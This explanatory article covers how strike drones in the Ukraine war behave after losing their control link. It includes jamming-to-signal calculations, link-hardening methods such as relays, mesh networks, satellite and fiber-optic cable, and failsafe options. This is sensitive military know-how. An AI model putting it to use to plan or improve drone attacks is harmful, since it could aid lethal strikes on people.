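# Strike drone behavior after loss of the control link

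## What is a drone's control link, and how does the drone know it is gone?

A strike drone is an uncrewed aircraft that attacks a target by dropping a munition on it or flying into it. Many strike drones have a pilot on the ground. The control link is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and usually carries video back. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), a set of international standards applicable since November 2026, defines the civil aviation equivalent, the "C2 Link" (for command and control), as the data link between aircraft and pilot station "for the purposes of managing the flight."

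Link loss means that usable commands no longer reach the drone, whatever the cause. Nobody can then give it new instructions, so its designers or crew have to decide beforehand what it will do. This link-loss response may be to hover, land, fly home or, on some weapons, complete an attack.

### Three kinds of strike drone

FPV (first-person-view) drones are small, cheap and flown by hand. The operator wears goggles that show the view from the drone's forward camera, and usually steers the drone straight into its target. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes the drones used by the Ukrainian team in which he served for six months. They had four propellers, a frame seven to 12 inches on a side and an explosive charge of up to 1.5 kilograms, and the operator was often as far as 10 kilometers away. To save money, the drones had no compass, satellite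 receiver or inertial navigation, so the operator relied on knowledge of the terrain and a navigator's spoken directions. Some FPV drones now trail an optical fiber instead of using radio. Jamming does not affect the fiber, but the link can still fail if the fiber snags.

Loitering munitions are weapons that can wait or search in the air before diving on a target. How much they depend on an operator varies widely. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares the Switchblade, which US soldiers guide by video during a flight of about 15 minutes, with the Harpy, which can search for air-defense radars for two and a half hours and attack one without any human input after launch. An operator who loses contact with a Switchblade can no longer aim it.

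One-way attack drones are larger and fly much farther, toward a place their crew chose before launch. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia builds as the Geran. In January 2025 the Kyiv Post described these drones as following a preloaded route by satellite and inertial navigation, with no remote control. Part of the fleet now has a control link. Zayakin and Ryan X (2026), in *China's drone modem pipeline*, report that Russian forces lost access to the Starlink satellite service in February 2026 and turned to Chinese-made mesh modems, radios that pass signals from one drone to the next. Drones near the border connect to repeaters on Russian or Belarusian soil and relay commands to others deeper inside Ukraine, so operators can steer by hand and exploit gaps in the air defenses. According to the Kyiv analysis center KI Insights, such a chain can hold a stable connection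 up to 150–175 kilometers from the last ground station, about twice the range in 2025 (Militarnyi, *Russia Extends Drone Control Range to 175 km Using Mesh Networks*, 2026). The video is delayed at that distance, but this matters little when the target is a railway or fuel depot.

Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) describes Ukrainian medium-range drones that also have a live connection to a distant operator. If weather, hills or jamming break that connection, a backup system navigates by matching the terrain below. The operator can then no longer redirect the drone, but it can still navigate, whereas an ordinary FPV drone that loses its link has no pilot.

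### Commands, video and position

Three signals matter here, and each can fail separately. The command uplink runs from the operator to the drone, and the video downlink runs from the drone to the operator. Satellite navigation, such as GPS, reaches the drone independently of the operator. Small drones typically carry the uplink and downlink over Wi-Fi or other license-exempt radio bands, though the UK government's *Countering drone threats to shipping* notes that control over 4G and 5G phone networks is becoming more common.

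Definitions of a lost link differ. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a training page for pilots, applies the term when the link fails in either direction. But the two failures leave the crew in very different positions, so it is clearer to use "link loss" only when commands stop reaching the drone.

If only the video fails, the drone still responds to the sticks and its software has no reason to begin a link-loss response, but the operator can no longer see where it is going. The Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov, quoted in 112.ua's *Russian EW blinding Ukrainian FPV drones*, says Russian units now try to cause this by blocking the picture just before the strike, when the operator needs it to aim accurately. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen reports hearing the same from engineers in a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026. They added that the analog video most FPV drones use is easy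 to detect and overpower.

If only the uplink fails, the operator may still see clear video, including the target, but be unable to steer the drone or call off the attack. This can happen because interference acts on receivers, and the command receiver is on the drone while the video receiver is with the operator.

Losing satellite navigation alone hardly affects a short-range FPV drone, since many carry no satellite receiver. A one-way attack drone can fall back on inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own measured movements, but small errors add up and the drone drifts off course. Drones with a full autopilot fall between these two cases. According to *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, in the manual for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, a drone that loses position data switches to a simpler flight mode and the pilot can keep flying by hand. Satellite navigation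 matters most once the control link is down, because the autopilot then tries to return, then to land, and can only descend if it has no position estimate.

### The steps of an attack

Losing the link disrupts an attack more at some steps than at others. The table lists what each step requires on an ordinary FPV drone, meaning a radio-controlled one without target-tracking software.

| Step | What happens | What it needs from the drone's link |
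|---|---|---|
| Find | Someone notices a possible target | Often nothing, because another drone may find it |
| Identify | The operator checks what the object is | Video |
| Select | The operator settles on this object and no other | Video |
| Approve | A person with the authority permits the strike | Nothing directly, but video if the approval is to rest on a current view |
| Track | The operator keeps the object in the picture while closing in | Video and commands |
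| Strike | The operator steers into it | Video and commands, almost to the end |
| Abort | The operator breaks off the attack, at any time until impact | Commands, and video or another observer to show the reason |

The order can vary. Approval may come before launch, when a commander sends the drone against a target that someone else has already found. In Jajcay's team, the navigator usually had both the FPV drone's video and the view from other reconnaissance systems following the target, and so could confirm or question what the operator saw.

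Radio contact tends to weaken as an FPV drone drops toward the ground because, Jajcay explains, buildings, hills and other obstacles come between it and the operator. Operators sometimes respond by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that momentum will carry it there after they lose control. This is much less precise against something as small as a doorway, and nobody can abort the attack during the last part of the flight. Newer drones replace momentum with terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers toward a target the operator has already locked. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes one continuing its attack after the signal drops.

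### Heartbeats and timeouts

A drone's software can detect that expected messages have stopped arriving, but it cannot directly sense that the operator has gone. The clearest public descriptions of how this works come from civilian systems.

Many small drones and ground stations regularly exchange a short message called a heartbeat. *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol*, part of the documentation for the common drone messaging standard MAVLink, says that components on radio links typically send one heartbeat a second and treat the other side as disconnected after missing four or five. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* says that this autopilot program, by default, triggers the response the user has configured after five seconds without a heartbeat from the ground station. That response may be to do nothing, land or fly back.

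A heartbeat shows only that something at the other end is transmitting. A faulty component can keep sending heartbeats if they come from a part of its program that doesn't detect the fault, and MAVLink's documentation warns developers to prevent this. A heartbeat also doesn't show that the link is good enough to fly by. ICAO counts a link as interrupted if it introduces too much delay or garbles too much data, even if signals are still arriving. It counts the link as "lost" only when the interruption outlasts a set period, the lost-link decision time.

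If the drone waits too short a time before treating the link as lost, it will react to gaps that would have closed by themselves. If it turned for home at every such gap, it would seldom finish a mission. Signal quality varies constantly in normal flight as distance changes and radio waves fade, as *Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks* (2026) points out. In combat, jamming can also cause brief gaps. In Zvezda's *Дроновод Гезик рассказал, как ошибаются новички при потере управления от РЭБ* (2026), a Russian military television report, the FPV operator Denis Gezik advises beginners who briefly lose control because of jamming not to jerk the sticks and to wait for the connection to return.

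A long timeout has a different drawback. According to PX4's manual, a hand-flown drone keeps following the last stick position it received until the timeout expires. If the pilot was in the middle of a turn, the drone keeps turning. At an illustrative speed of 20 meters a second, it would fly 100 meters in five seconds with nobody steering.

PX4 eases the conflict by using two delays. After a short first timeout, the drone stops following the last stick positions it received and switches to a hold, in which it hovers or circles. A second delay, which users can lengthen for long-range flights, gives the link time to recover before the drone returns or lands. This works well for an aircraft that can hold its position, but the FPV drones Jajcay describes have no comparable safe pause because they cannot really hover and have no navigation equipment.

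The delivery company DroneUp uses two timeouts in one civilian aircraft, according to Lamprecht's *Link Loss (LTE)*, a draft page from the company's product manual. If the autopilot loses contact with the onboard computer (the Skynode) for five seconds while flying a mission or holding, it switches to a return flight along the planned path. If the aircraft loses contact with the company's server, the onboard software waits 45 seconds for contact to resume, then checks that the delivery winch is locked and sends the aircraft home. Lamprecht does not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that phone networks drop out routinely and a connection inside an airframe should not. The long wait is also less dangerous than it would be on a hand-flown drone, because the autopilot is still following a planned route.

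### Why the drone often cannot tell the cause

Jamming overwhelms a receiver with interference so that it cannot read the wanted signal. Taran (2025), in *Radio frequencies become a new frontline in the Russian-Ukrainian war*, compares it to an intruder with a megaphone arriving at a construction site where two workers are shouting instructions. Whether jamming succeeds depends on the jammer's power and on how far the jammer and the operator are from the drone. A jammed drone may receive corrupted data, rather than no data, and respond incorrectly, according to UK Civil Aviation Authority guidance summarized in sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026).

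Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real. It usually targets satellite navigation, giving the drone a wrong position and leading it off course. The control link may still be working, in which case no timeout expires. Commands can in principle be spoofed too, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) lists forged messages and takeover among the threats to control links. On the Ukrainian front, though, Schwennesen found Russian electronic warfare far more effective at jamming with broadband noise than at systematic spoofing.

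Drones often lose their link without enemy action. A hill or a tall building blocks the signal, or the drone flies out of range. Jajcay's team lost drones to its own side's jammers and to other drones on the same channel. ArduPilot's documentation lists other causes, including a radio without power, a loose wire and an operator who has switched off the ground station. DroneUp's manual also lists a server failure.

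Most of these have the same effect on board: valid messages stop. ArduPilot's heartbeat check triggers the same response whether a wire is loose or the drone is out of range. A receiver can pick up further clues. Strong radio energy with nothing readable in it suggests jamming, while a signal that fades gradually suggests distance. Schwennesen reports that Ukrainian control software now gives pilots jamming diagnostics in real time. But these clues are not conclusive, particularly when an attacker disguises the jamming. *Detecting Stealthy Jamming Attacks in UAV Networks* models an attacker who adjusts transmitting power to resemble ordinary interference. In this model, the defending software can only estimate how likely an attack is, and it is penalized for both false alarms and missed attacks.

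Even people with more information than the drone find it hard to tell why control was lost. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), an analyst with Typhoon, a drone unit of Ukraine's National Guard, says that when a pilot loses control, for example ten minutes into a flight, the unit reviews the frequencies, the drone's altitude and its route to work out why. The unit collects these records over longer periods because the patterns emerge only across many flights.

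## How common is link loss in combat, and can the link be protected?

Attacks by radio-controlled FPV drones in Ukraine commonly end because the drone loses its link. One Ukrainian team lost about a third of its sorties to jamming by one side or the other. The risk is highest in the last few hundred meters, when the operator most needs control. Crews can protect the link in several ways. One is to use a fiber-optic cable, which cannot be jammed, but it can snag or break and has become much more expensive in 2026.

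### Why jamming works best close to the target

A drone's receiver can pick out the operator's commands only if they arrive strong enough compared with everything else in the same band. Engineers measure this with the jamming-to-signal ratio, which is the power the receiver gets from the jammer divided by the power it gets from the operator. A radio signal spreads out as it travels. In free space, with nothing in the way, its power falls with the square of the distance, so at twice the distance a quarter as much arrives. If the jammer and the operator use the same band and antennas of equal gain (antennas that concentrate power toward the drone equally well), the other terms cancel and leave:

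jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power / operator power) × (operator distance / jammer distance)²

Both distances run from the transmitter to the drone. Suppose the operator transmits at 1 watt and a jammer near the target transmits at 10 watts. Partway through the flight, when both are 5 kilometers from the drone, the ratio is 10 × 1², or 10. Once the operator is 10 kilometers away and the jammer only 500 meters away, it is 10 × 20², or 4,000. Engineers usually give such ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is another factor of ten, so the ratio has risen from 10 dB to 36 dB. It rose because the drone flew toward the jammer and away from the operator, while the jammer's power stayed the same.

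The numbers are illustrative, and the ratio at which a link fails depends on the radio. Some radios can recover a signal weaker than the interference, so a link may still work at a ratio of 10, although keeping it working at 4,000 is far harder.

By the same calculation, video can still reach the operator after the drone stops receiving commands. A jammer beside the target is about as far from the operator as the drone is, so it has no distance advantage at the operator's receiver. If the drone sends its video at 1 watt, the jamming-to-signal ratio there stays near 10, while the ratio at the drone climbs into the thousands.

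Calculations that assume free space overstate how well the operator's link resists jamming. As the drone descends, obstacles weaken the commands further, while a jammer on or beside the target may still have a clear line of sight to the drone. Jammers are often at the target. Jajcay describes Ukrainian infantry and vehicles carrying small portable ones, which troops switched on whenever they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was.

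### How many drones fail to arrive

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, produced the best-known early estimates. The Washington Post's *The Ukraine war is revolutionizing military technology. Whoever masters it wins* (2023) cites RUSI's findings that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month, and that quadcopters lasted an average of three flights and fixed-wing drones six. These numbers cover losses from every cause. The flight counts also describe aircraft meant to return, so they are of little use for assessing FPV drones, which do not return even from a successful attack.

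RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a field study published in February 2025, reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach their target, depending on the part of the front and the skill of the operator. Jamming causes only some of these failures, and the range alone does not show how many.

The most useful source for a breakdown by cause is Jajcay's record of his team's sorties in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025.

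| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
| Drone hit the target but did not explode | About 10% |
| Own side's jamming, without warning, brought it down | About 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered | At least 3% |
| Everything else (the remainder) | About 10% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other categories, assuming they do not overlap. It would have to include every crash into a tree or power line, every battery that died in flight and every drone lost behind a hill. On these figures, a little under half of the sorties never hit the target, and enemy jamming accounts for about two-thirds of those.

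Jajcay gives no total number of sorties, and one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting cannot represent the whole front. The 31 percent figure probably overstates what jamming does to a careful crew, because commanders sometimes insisted on flying when enemy jammers were almost certainly on. It also leaves out the missions the team declined, so it probably understates jamming's total effect. Counting the missions declined because of weather, technical problems or interference lowers the success rate from 43 percent to between 20 and 30 percent. When its own side announced jamming in advance, the team could not take off, sometimes for several hours.

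An estimate from another unit supports the same conclusion. In TWZ's May 2025 interview *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War*, the commander of the drone battalion of Ukraine's Azov brigade, call sign Yas, put the chance of success at about 50 percent for a working fiber-optic drone and said it could fall to 30 percent for radio drones. These figures were his impression rather than a count, and he described the 50 percent first as the chance of striking the target and later as the chance of reaching it. Jamming cannot affect the cable, yet by his estimate about half of the fiber-optic drones still failed, so jamming cannot explain all the failures of radio drones. The 20-point gap does not measure the effect of jamming exactly either, because fiber-optic drones fail in ways that radio drones do not, and Yas also blamed crowded frequencies for the radio drones' lower rate.

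Figures for longer-range drones mostly measure how well air defenses stop them. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that figure for Ukrainian attacks on well-defended sites, citing a RUSI finding based on interviews with Ukrainian officers. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, gives an interception rate of 92 percent for Russia's Shahed-type drones in May 2026. Many of these drones have no control link.

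Even a crew that keeps careful records will struggle to tell why it lost each drone. The operator usually sees only that the picture broke up or the drone stopped responding, and the wreck lies in enemy territory. Jamming is strongest near the target, where the ground also blocks the signal and soldiers shoot at the drone. If a half-second of interference pushes a drone into a power line that a better pilot would have cleared, the crew could fairly record the loss as jamming or as pilot error. Faulty equipment can also look much like jamming. About a quarter of the drones Jajcay's team received could not take off, most often because of a bad radio receiver or video transmitter, and a receiver could pass the check on the ground and then fail in the air.

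### Changing frequency

A jammer affects only the frequencies it covers, so the oldest defense is to switch to other frequencies. A crew can fit radios for a less crowded band, or use a link that hops rapidly between channels in a pattern the enemy cannot predict. If the link hops across a band ten times as wide as its signal, a jammer that cannot follow the hops has to spread its power over the whole band, so on average only a tenth of it falls on the channel in use. In the example above, this would cut the ratio from 36 dB to 26 dB, which helps a good deal but does not cancel the effect of distance.

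Molloy, who interviewed 38 Ukrainians and Australians, reports that FPV drones used mainly two frequency bands in 2023 but had spread over a much wider range by 2025. Jamming the whole range takes many more jammers than the armies have, so gaps remain. Video has also been moving from analog to digital. Anyone who tuned a portable receiver to the right frequency could watch a drone's analog video and work out where it was heading.

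Gaps in the jamming do not last long. According to Yas, Russian forces learn to jam a control channel and quickly distribute the solution, the Ukrainians change channels, and the Russians catch up again. Staying ahead requires a constant supply of new radios, circuit boards and software. Many crews also use cheap analog parts that limit them to the same few channels. Jajcay recalls as many as a dozen teams competing for a handful of frequencies and waiting up to half an hour to take off.

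Some drones avoid the military bands. According to Molloy, a growing number carry SIM cards for Ukrainian mobile networks, including Kyivstar and Vodafone, so that an operator can control them or correct their aim over the mobile internet. This link works only where the network has coverage and still accepts the card.

### Relays

A relay receives the operator's signal and resends it from somewhere closer to the drone or with a clearer line of sight to it. Yas's crews sometimes land a relay drone on the roof of a building before sending a second drone inside, and he says the picture was "just perfect." Larger drones also use relays. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes a regiment that pairs each of two types of loitering munition with a fixed-wing reconnaissance aircraft, which finds targets and relays the radio signal.

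By the same formula, placing a 1-watt relay 1 kilometer from the drone in the earlier example cuts the ratio at the drone from 4,000 (36 dB) to 40 (16 dB). But the relay must also receive the operator's commands. If it sits on the straight line between the drone and the operator, it is 9 kilometers from the operator and 1.5 kilometers from the jammer, so the ratio at its own receiver is 360, or about 26 dB. The weaker hop limits the whole link, so the real improvement is from 36 dB to 26 dB. Crews can do better if the two hops use different bands or if the relay flies high. Height also gives the relay a view over hills and rooftops that would block the operator's own signal.

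But the crew has to keep a second aircraft in place for every attack, and if it crashes, runs out of power or is shot down, every drone that relies on it loses its link at once.

### Mesh networks

A mesh network reduces this dependence on a single relay. Each radio can pass data to several neighbors, and the network finds another route if one drops out. Michael Bohnert of the research organization RAND compares a mesh network to several bucket brigades standing side by side and passing buckets between the lines (Moroziuk, 2026, *'Very difficult to defeat'*). He calls it "a 15-year-old consumer technology" and says the hard part is making it work over long distances while everything is moving.

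On September 29, 2026, Russian forces released footage of a mesh-controlled strike on the Inkom business center in Kyiv, a city full of jammers. According to the radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov, whom Moroziuk quotes, a jet-powered Geran-5 hit the building while a second jet drone circled above it at an altitude of nearly 3 kilometers. The second drone relayed the Geran-5's signal and filmed the attack.

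The relay's altitude helps explain why the city's jammers did not stop the strike. It kept the relay at least about 3 kilometers from any jammer on the ground and gave it a line of sight to the target that a distant ground station would not have had. The Geran-5 was not protected by distance, because it was diving toward any jammers near the building. How often this works cannot be judged from one video, because an army that releases footage of its successes has little reason to release its failures.

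A mesh fails when too few aircraft are in range of one another. Spare routes require extra drones to relay the signal, and near the far end of a long chain there may be only one route. Every extra hop adds some delay. Destroying the ground station at the start of a chain can cut off the drones that depend on it. The radios are commercially available, so much of the expense is in keeping enough aircraft in the air.

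### Satellite internet

The Zozulia, a Ukrainian one-way attack drone the size of a small car, doesn't use a chain. A crew near the front launches it from a catapult, and an operator who may be anywhere in Ukraine then flies it over satellite internet. A crew member told Farrell that the unit's new drones "don't lose signal." This is one satisfied user's view, but there is a physical reason to take it seriously. The drone's antenna receives much more strongly from the sky than from the ground, so the formula's assumption of equal gain doesn't hold. With equal gain, even a weak jammer would easily overpower the satellite's signal, because the satellite is hundreds of kilometers away or more. Jamming is still possible, but it requires more power or a better position.

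Satellite links don't have to be expensive. The US-built Hornet, which Ukraine uses against trucks on supply roads, carries a Starlink terminal and costs around $5,000. That is about ten times the $500 in materials that Jajcay gives for an FPV sortie, but the Hornet flies much farther. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international affairs, puts the range of such drones at 30 to 200 kilometers.

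Starlink's weakness is that SpaceX controls it. In February 2026, the company ended its use by Russian forces by blocking unauthorized terminals. An outage or a change of policy could also cut off Ukraine. Changing frequencies, a possible response to jamming, doesn't help a unit that has lost its provider, so the unit has to find a different kind of link.

### Fiber-optic cable

A fiber-optic drone carries a spool of glass fiber that unwinds behind it as it flies. The fiber transmits commands to the drone and video back to the operator as light. The control link has no radio receiver, so it cannot be jammed.

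Molloy dates the first documented use of fiber-optic drones in Ukraine to March 7, 2024, when Beskrestnov identified Russian ones. They appeared in large numbers that August, after Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and came to depend on a single supply road. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, argues that the drones helped make the Ukrainian position in Kursk unsustainable and contributed to Ukraine losing 25 percent more vehicles than Russia there. Sutea relies partly on strike videos that Russian war bloggers chose to publish, which probably overstate how well the drones performed.

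Cable also works without line of sight. A soldier whom Molloy interviewed describes flying cable drones down hallways and stairwells into basements, where a radio drone would lose its signal. Other crews land a cable drone beside a road and wait for a vehicle, which they can do because the drone doesn't need a radio transmitter that uses a lot of power.

Fiber links fail mechanically. Trees and wires can catch the fiber, and the drone cannot safely circle a target or double back because it may tangle the line. In the overgrown parts of Kursk, according to another of Molloy's interviewees, Russian drones had to fly so slowly to avoid snags that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. An enemy drone can also cut the fiber with its propellers, as a Russian drone does in footage shown by TWZ. Commands and video share one strand, so a break cuts off both at once.

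A fiber-optic link's reliability depends as much on how the spool is made as on how the drone is flown. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) explains that the bare fiber is ruined if a machine kinks it, winds it unevenly or pulls it too tight. Russia orders ready-wound spools from China and adapts its drones to fit them, while most Ukrainian makers wind their own on homemade machines. A Ukrainian manufacturer, Alexey Babenko, reportedly said in April 2025 that Ukraine's longer spools succeeded only 30 percent of the time at 15 kilometers, against 80 percent for Russian flights of up to 20 kilometers. His figures are a year and a half old, but soldiers were still complaining in January 2026 of spools that failed to unwind properly. The spool also weighs more than a kilogram, and the explosive charge on these drones is often no heavier than that.

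Cost has changed quickly. In spring 2025, Yas was paying about $1,200 for a drone with a range of up to 10 kilometers. Around the same time, Jajcay estimated that cable roughly doubled a drone's price. Fiber has since become scarce, partly because companies are buying it for data centers. Ukrainian soldier Dimko Zhluktenko said in May that a 50-kilometer spool had gone from $300 to "easily $2500" (404 Media, 2026).

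That may be close to the worst case. According to DroneXL (2026), Western suppliers were quoting $33 to $35 a kilometer in March, or up to $1,750 for 50 kilometers of bare fiber before winding. But the wholesale price in China in January was $5.83 a kilometer, or about $290 for 50 kilometers. A large buyer with a Chinese contract may therefore pay a fraction of what a volunteer group pays on the open market. Ukraine's Defense Ministry describes price increases of two to six times, and since late March it has let manufacturers adjust their contract prices to match.

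### How far has cable spread?

*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, September 2026) reported that fiber-optic models make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Serhii Melnyk, a Ukrainian military analyst, told Ukrainska Pravda in January that fiber-optic drones were no more than 15 percent of drones along the entire front. Yas, whose brigade belongs to the National Guard, put the share in his battalion at under 5 percent in spring 2025. Zhluktenko said in May 2026 that soldiers were using fiber less than before because of the price.

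Delivery numbers help reconcile some of these claims. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) gives the ministry's count of 374,000 fiber-optic drones delivered under central contracts in 2025. Molloy puts Ukraine's FPV production that year at 4.5 million, so these deliveries equal about 8 percent of it. Units also buy drones themselves, which would bring the fiber-optic share closer to Melnyk's 15 percent.

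By April 2026, however, the ministry had already delivered more than 92 percent of the previous year's total, or at least 86,000 drones a month. Ukrainian forces used a little over 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, according to Molloy. At that rate, central deliveries alone would have covered around 40 percent of the drones used, though the share would be smaller if use had grown much. Cable use clearly grew in early 2026, and 70 percent is believable for a well-supplied service, but that figure should not be applied to the whole army. Zhluktenko may also be right about units that have to buy their own spools.

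Gwara Media (2026) quotes a Ukrainian operator in the Kharkiv region who said that 90 percent of the drones Russian forces use for attacks in the combat area fly on fiber, some with 50-kilometer spools. That is one soldier's estimate for one area. Most Ukrainian units typically flew shorter distances in January, from 15 to 25 kilometers.

### Does jamming make autonomy unavoidable?

Many writers on drone warfare treat onboard autonomy as the natural answer to jamming. The RSIS commentary argues that AI guidance "eliminates the need for a communications link" between drone and operator, making the drone immune to jamming, and that Russian electronic warfare has failed to keep up.

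The Hornet, the commentary's main example, does not fit the commentary's claim very well. It is presented as a typical AI-guided drone, but it also carries a Starlink terminal. Its makers kept the operator connected and added guidance that can take over when the link fails. Homing in on a truck is also a different task from deciding which truck to attack. A drone that needs no commands at the end of its flight may still need satellite navigation to reach the area, and that navigation can be jammed separately.

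Armies are buying hundreds of thousands of drones that a person controls through fiber-optic cable, which is the stronger objection to the claim that jamming leaves them no choice but autonomy. Within the usual range of 15 to 25 kilometers, the cable lets an operator watch the target, steer and break off the attack until impact, however strong the jamming is. Armies can also use weapons that jamming does not stop, such as mortars, which Jajcay found could have done most of his team's work more cheaply.

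Armies still have reasons to want autonomy, even with fiber-optic cable. Cable is awkward in forests, and armies buy most of their fiber on a world market where they compete with data-center builders. It is also little help to a drone that has to fly 100 kilometers to a supply road. At that range, an army must choose between a satellite service that the provider can withdraw, a chain of relay aircraft that the enemy can break, and software that works without either. Onboard guidance also takes away little flexibility, since a drone with a good link can leave it unused until the last seconds of an attack. Most of the evidence on how much it improves the hit rate comes from manufacturers' claims.

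Ukraine is developing both terminal guidance and fiber-optic spools. Molloy describes them as parallel upgrades to the same FPV drones, and Sutea expects cable to be used alongside radio rather than replace it.

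## When does a drone hover, land, return or destroy itself?

After link loss, a drone hovers, lands, returns or destroys itself if its maker or crew chose that response beforehand and the drone can still carry it out. Returning, for example, requires navigation and enough battery, and self-destruction requires a working fuse. Makers of civilian drones publish detailed descriptions of how their drones respond, but weapons makers disclose very little. The civilian responses protect the aircraft and the people below it, on the assumption that the launch point is safe and that whoever finds a landed drone will do no harm with it. Neither assumption is reliable for a drone carrying explosives over a battlefield.

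### What civilian designers chose

The operator of Skydio's X10 quadcopter sets most of the response before takeoff, according to the US drone maker (Skydio, 2024). When the link fails, the X10 tries to reconnect and starts a timer. While the timer runs, a drone under manual control stops and hovers, but one on an automatic task continues it. When the timer expires, the drone returns or keeps hovering, as the operator chose. It can navigate back by satellite or with its cameras, and it lands by itself.

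The X10 returns to a home point if the operator has set one. Otherwise it flies to the last place where it was tracking a subject, or to the takeoff point if it has tracked nothing. This makes sense for a drone that follows its owner along a trail, but on a weapon the last subject tracked would probably be the target.

Every time pilots switch on the Falcon 8+, an Intel drone that the surveying company Topcon sells in its own edition, they have to choose one of three link-loss procedures. With the first, the drone descends and lands where it is. With the second, it flies home at its current height, but if it is less than about 20 meters above the takeoff point, it climbs to that height first. With the third, it climbs to the greatest height it has reached on that flight and then flies home. The extra height helps it clear obstacles, but Topcon warns that the climb can drain a battery that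 is already low.

If satellite navigation fails as well, the Falcon 8+ lands directly, whatever the pilot chose, and drifts with the wind on the way down. It descends at 1.5 meters a second, so it takes a minute to land from a height of 90 meters. In a wind of 5 meters a second, it could land 300 meters from where it began to descend.

If the link returns partway through a procedure, the Falcon 8+ immediately stops the procedure and returns control to the pilot. This suits surveying, but at the edge of a jammed area, where the signal comes and goes, the same rule could make a drone repeatedly start for home and stop until its battery ran low.

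Both companies leave the choice to someone who knows the site, because flying straight home may be safe over a field but dangerous among cranes. Soldiers have the same reason to choose for each mission, but each option has further drawbacks for them.

### Keeping the last command

The simplest response to a lost link is to keep following the operator's last command. This requires no navigation or stored route, and it can get a drone through a brief loss of signal.

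In *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones*, Mekdad, Acar and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the control link stays down. They jammed a Crazyflie 2.1, a palm-sized research quadcopter, by covering its radio channel with continuous noise. The drone crashed in autonomous mode, but in manual mode it stayed in the air and kept following its last command.

Although the drone that did worse was called autonomous, it still received its commands by radio, from a computer program instead of a person. The team attributes the crash to the lack of a safe mode. Without one, the Crazyflie had no proper response to link loss, so what it did depended on how it was flying at the time.

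This test of one small drone in a controlled setting is weak evidence about how larger aircraft behave. The manual result is also less reassuring than it looks, since the Crazyflie presumably stayed in place because that was its last command. An FPV drone is usually moving forward when jamming cuts the link, and late in an attack it is also descending.

### Hovering and landing

To hover in one place, a multirotor drone has to track its position using satellite signals or a camera pointed at the ground. Otherwise it drifts. Fixed-wing drones cannot hover and have to circle. In civilian use, hovering or circling after the link is lost keeps the aircraft where its operator expects it to be.

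A drone that hovers in a jammed area stays jammed because its distances from the jammer and the operator don't change. In the earlier example of a drone 500 meters from a jammer and 10 kilometers from its operator, the jamming-to-signal ratio stays at 4,000. The soldiers below also have little reason to switch the jammer off while they can still hear the motors, and a stationary drone is easier to shoot. Hovering helps if the cause is brief, as when the crew's own side is jamming and then stops, but the drone usually can't tell whether it is.

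Landing uses less battery than any other controlled response. It requires a reasonably flat surface and, if the location matters, a working position estimate. It prevents an uncontrolled fall, and a civilian owner can usually collect the drone afterward. Topcon's ground station stores the drone's last known position to help the pilot find it.

On a battlefield, the enemy may reach a landed drone before its operators do. Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues (2018) warned in *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* that someone could steal a civilian drone that hovers and then lands, or take its payload. The enemy could recover a strike drone's explosive charge, a working radio and any flight records in its memory. If the charge is still live, the drone is also dangerous to anyone who comes across it.

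### Moving to regain the signal

Skydio advises pilots who notice the link weakening to fly closer to the controller or away from whatever is blocking the signal. After link loss, software can do something similar by making the drone climb or retrace its route to the last place where it received commands. Retracing requires a stored route, a position estimate and spare battery power.

Retreating can be very effective against a jammer near the target. Suppose, in the same example, the jammer is straight ahead of the drone and the operator is straight behind it. If the drone backs up 1.5 kilometers, it is 8.5 kilometers from the operator and 2 kilometers from the jammer, and the ratio falls from 4,000 to about 180. At 20 meters a second, the retreat takes 75 seconds.

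Climbing alone helps less. If the drone starts level with the jammer and rises 500 meters, the ratio only halves, to about 2,000. Climbing helps much more if a hill was blocking the operator's signal, because it restores the line of sight. But if the hill was shielding the drone from the jammer, climbing makes the jamming worse.

Even if a drone retreats successfully, its target is still inside the jammed area, so the operator has to find another approach, wait for the jamming to stop or give up. FPV drones without navigation equipment, like those of Jajcay's team, cannot retrace a route.

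### Returning to the launch point

Returning suits reusable drones. Large armed drones and small ones that drop grenades fly home even after a successful mission, so they already carry enough battery or fuel for the trip. Drones built to crash into their targets do not carry this reserve, and keeping one would cut the attack range of an FPV drone by about half.

Afman and colleagues note that "return to home" also needs working GPS, and that interference with GPS can end in a crash or an unmanaged landing. Armies often jam satellite navigation as well as control links, so a drone can lose both at once. It may still be able to navigate with cameras like the X10's, if it carries a computer that can use them.

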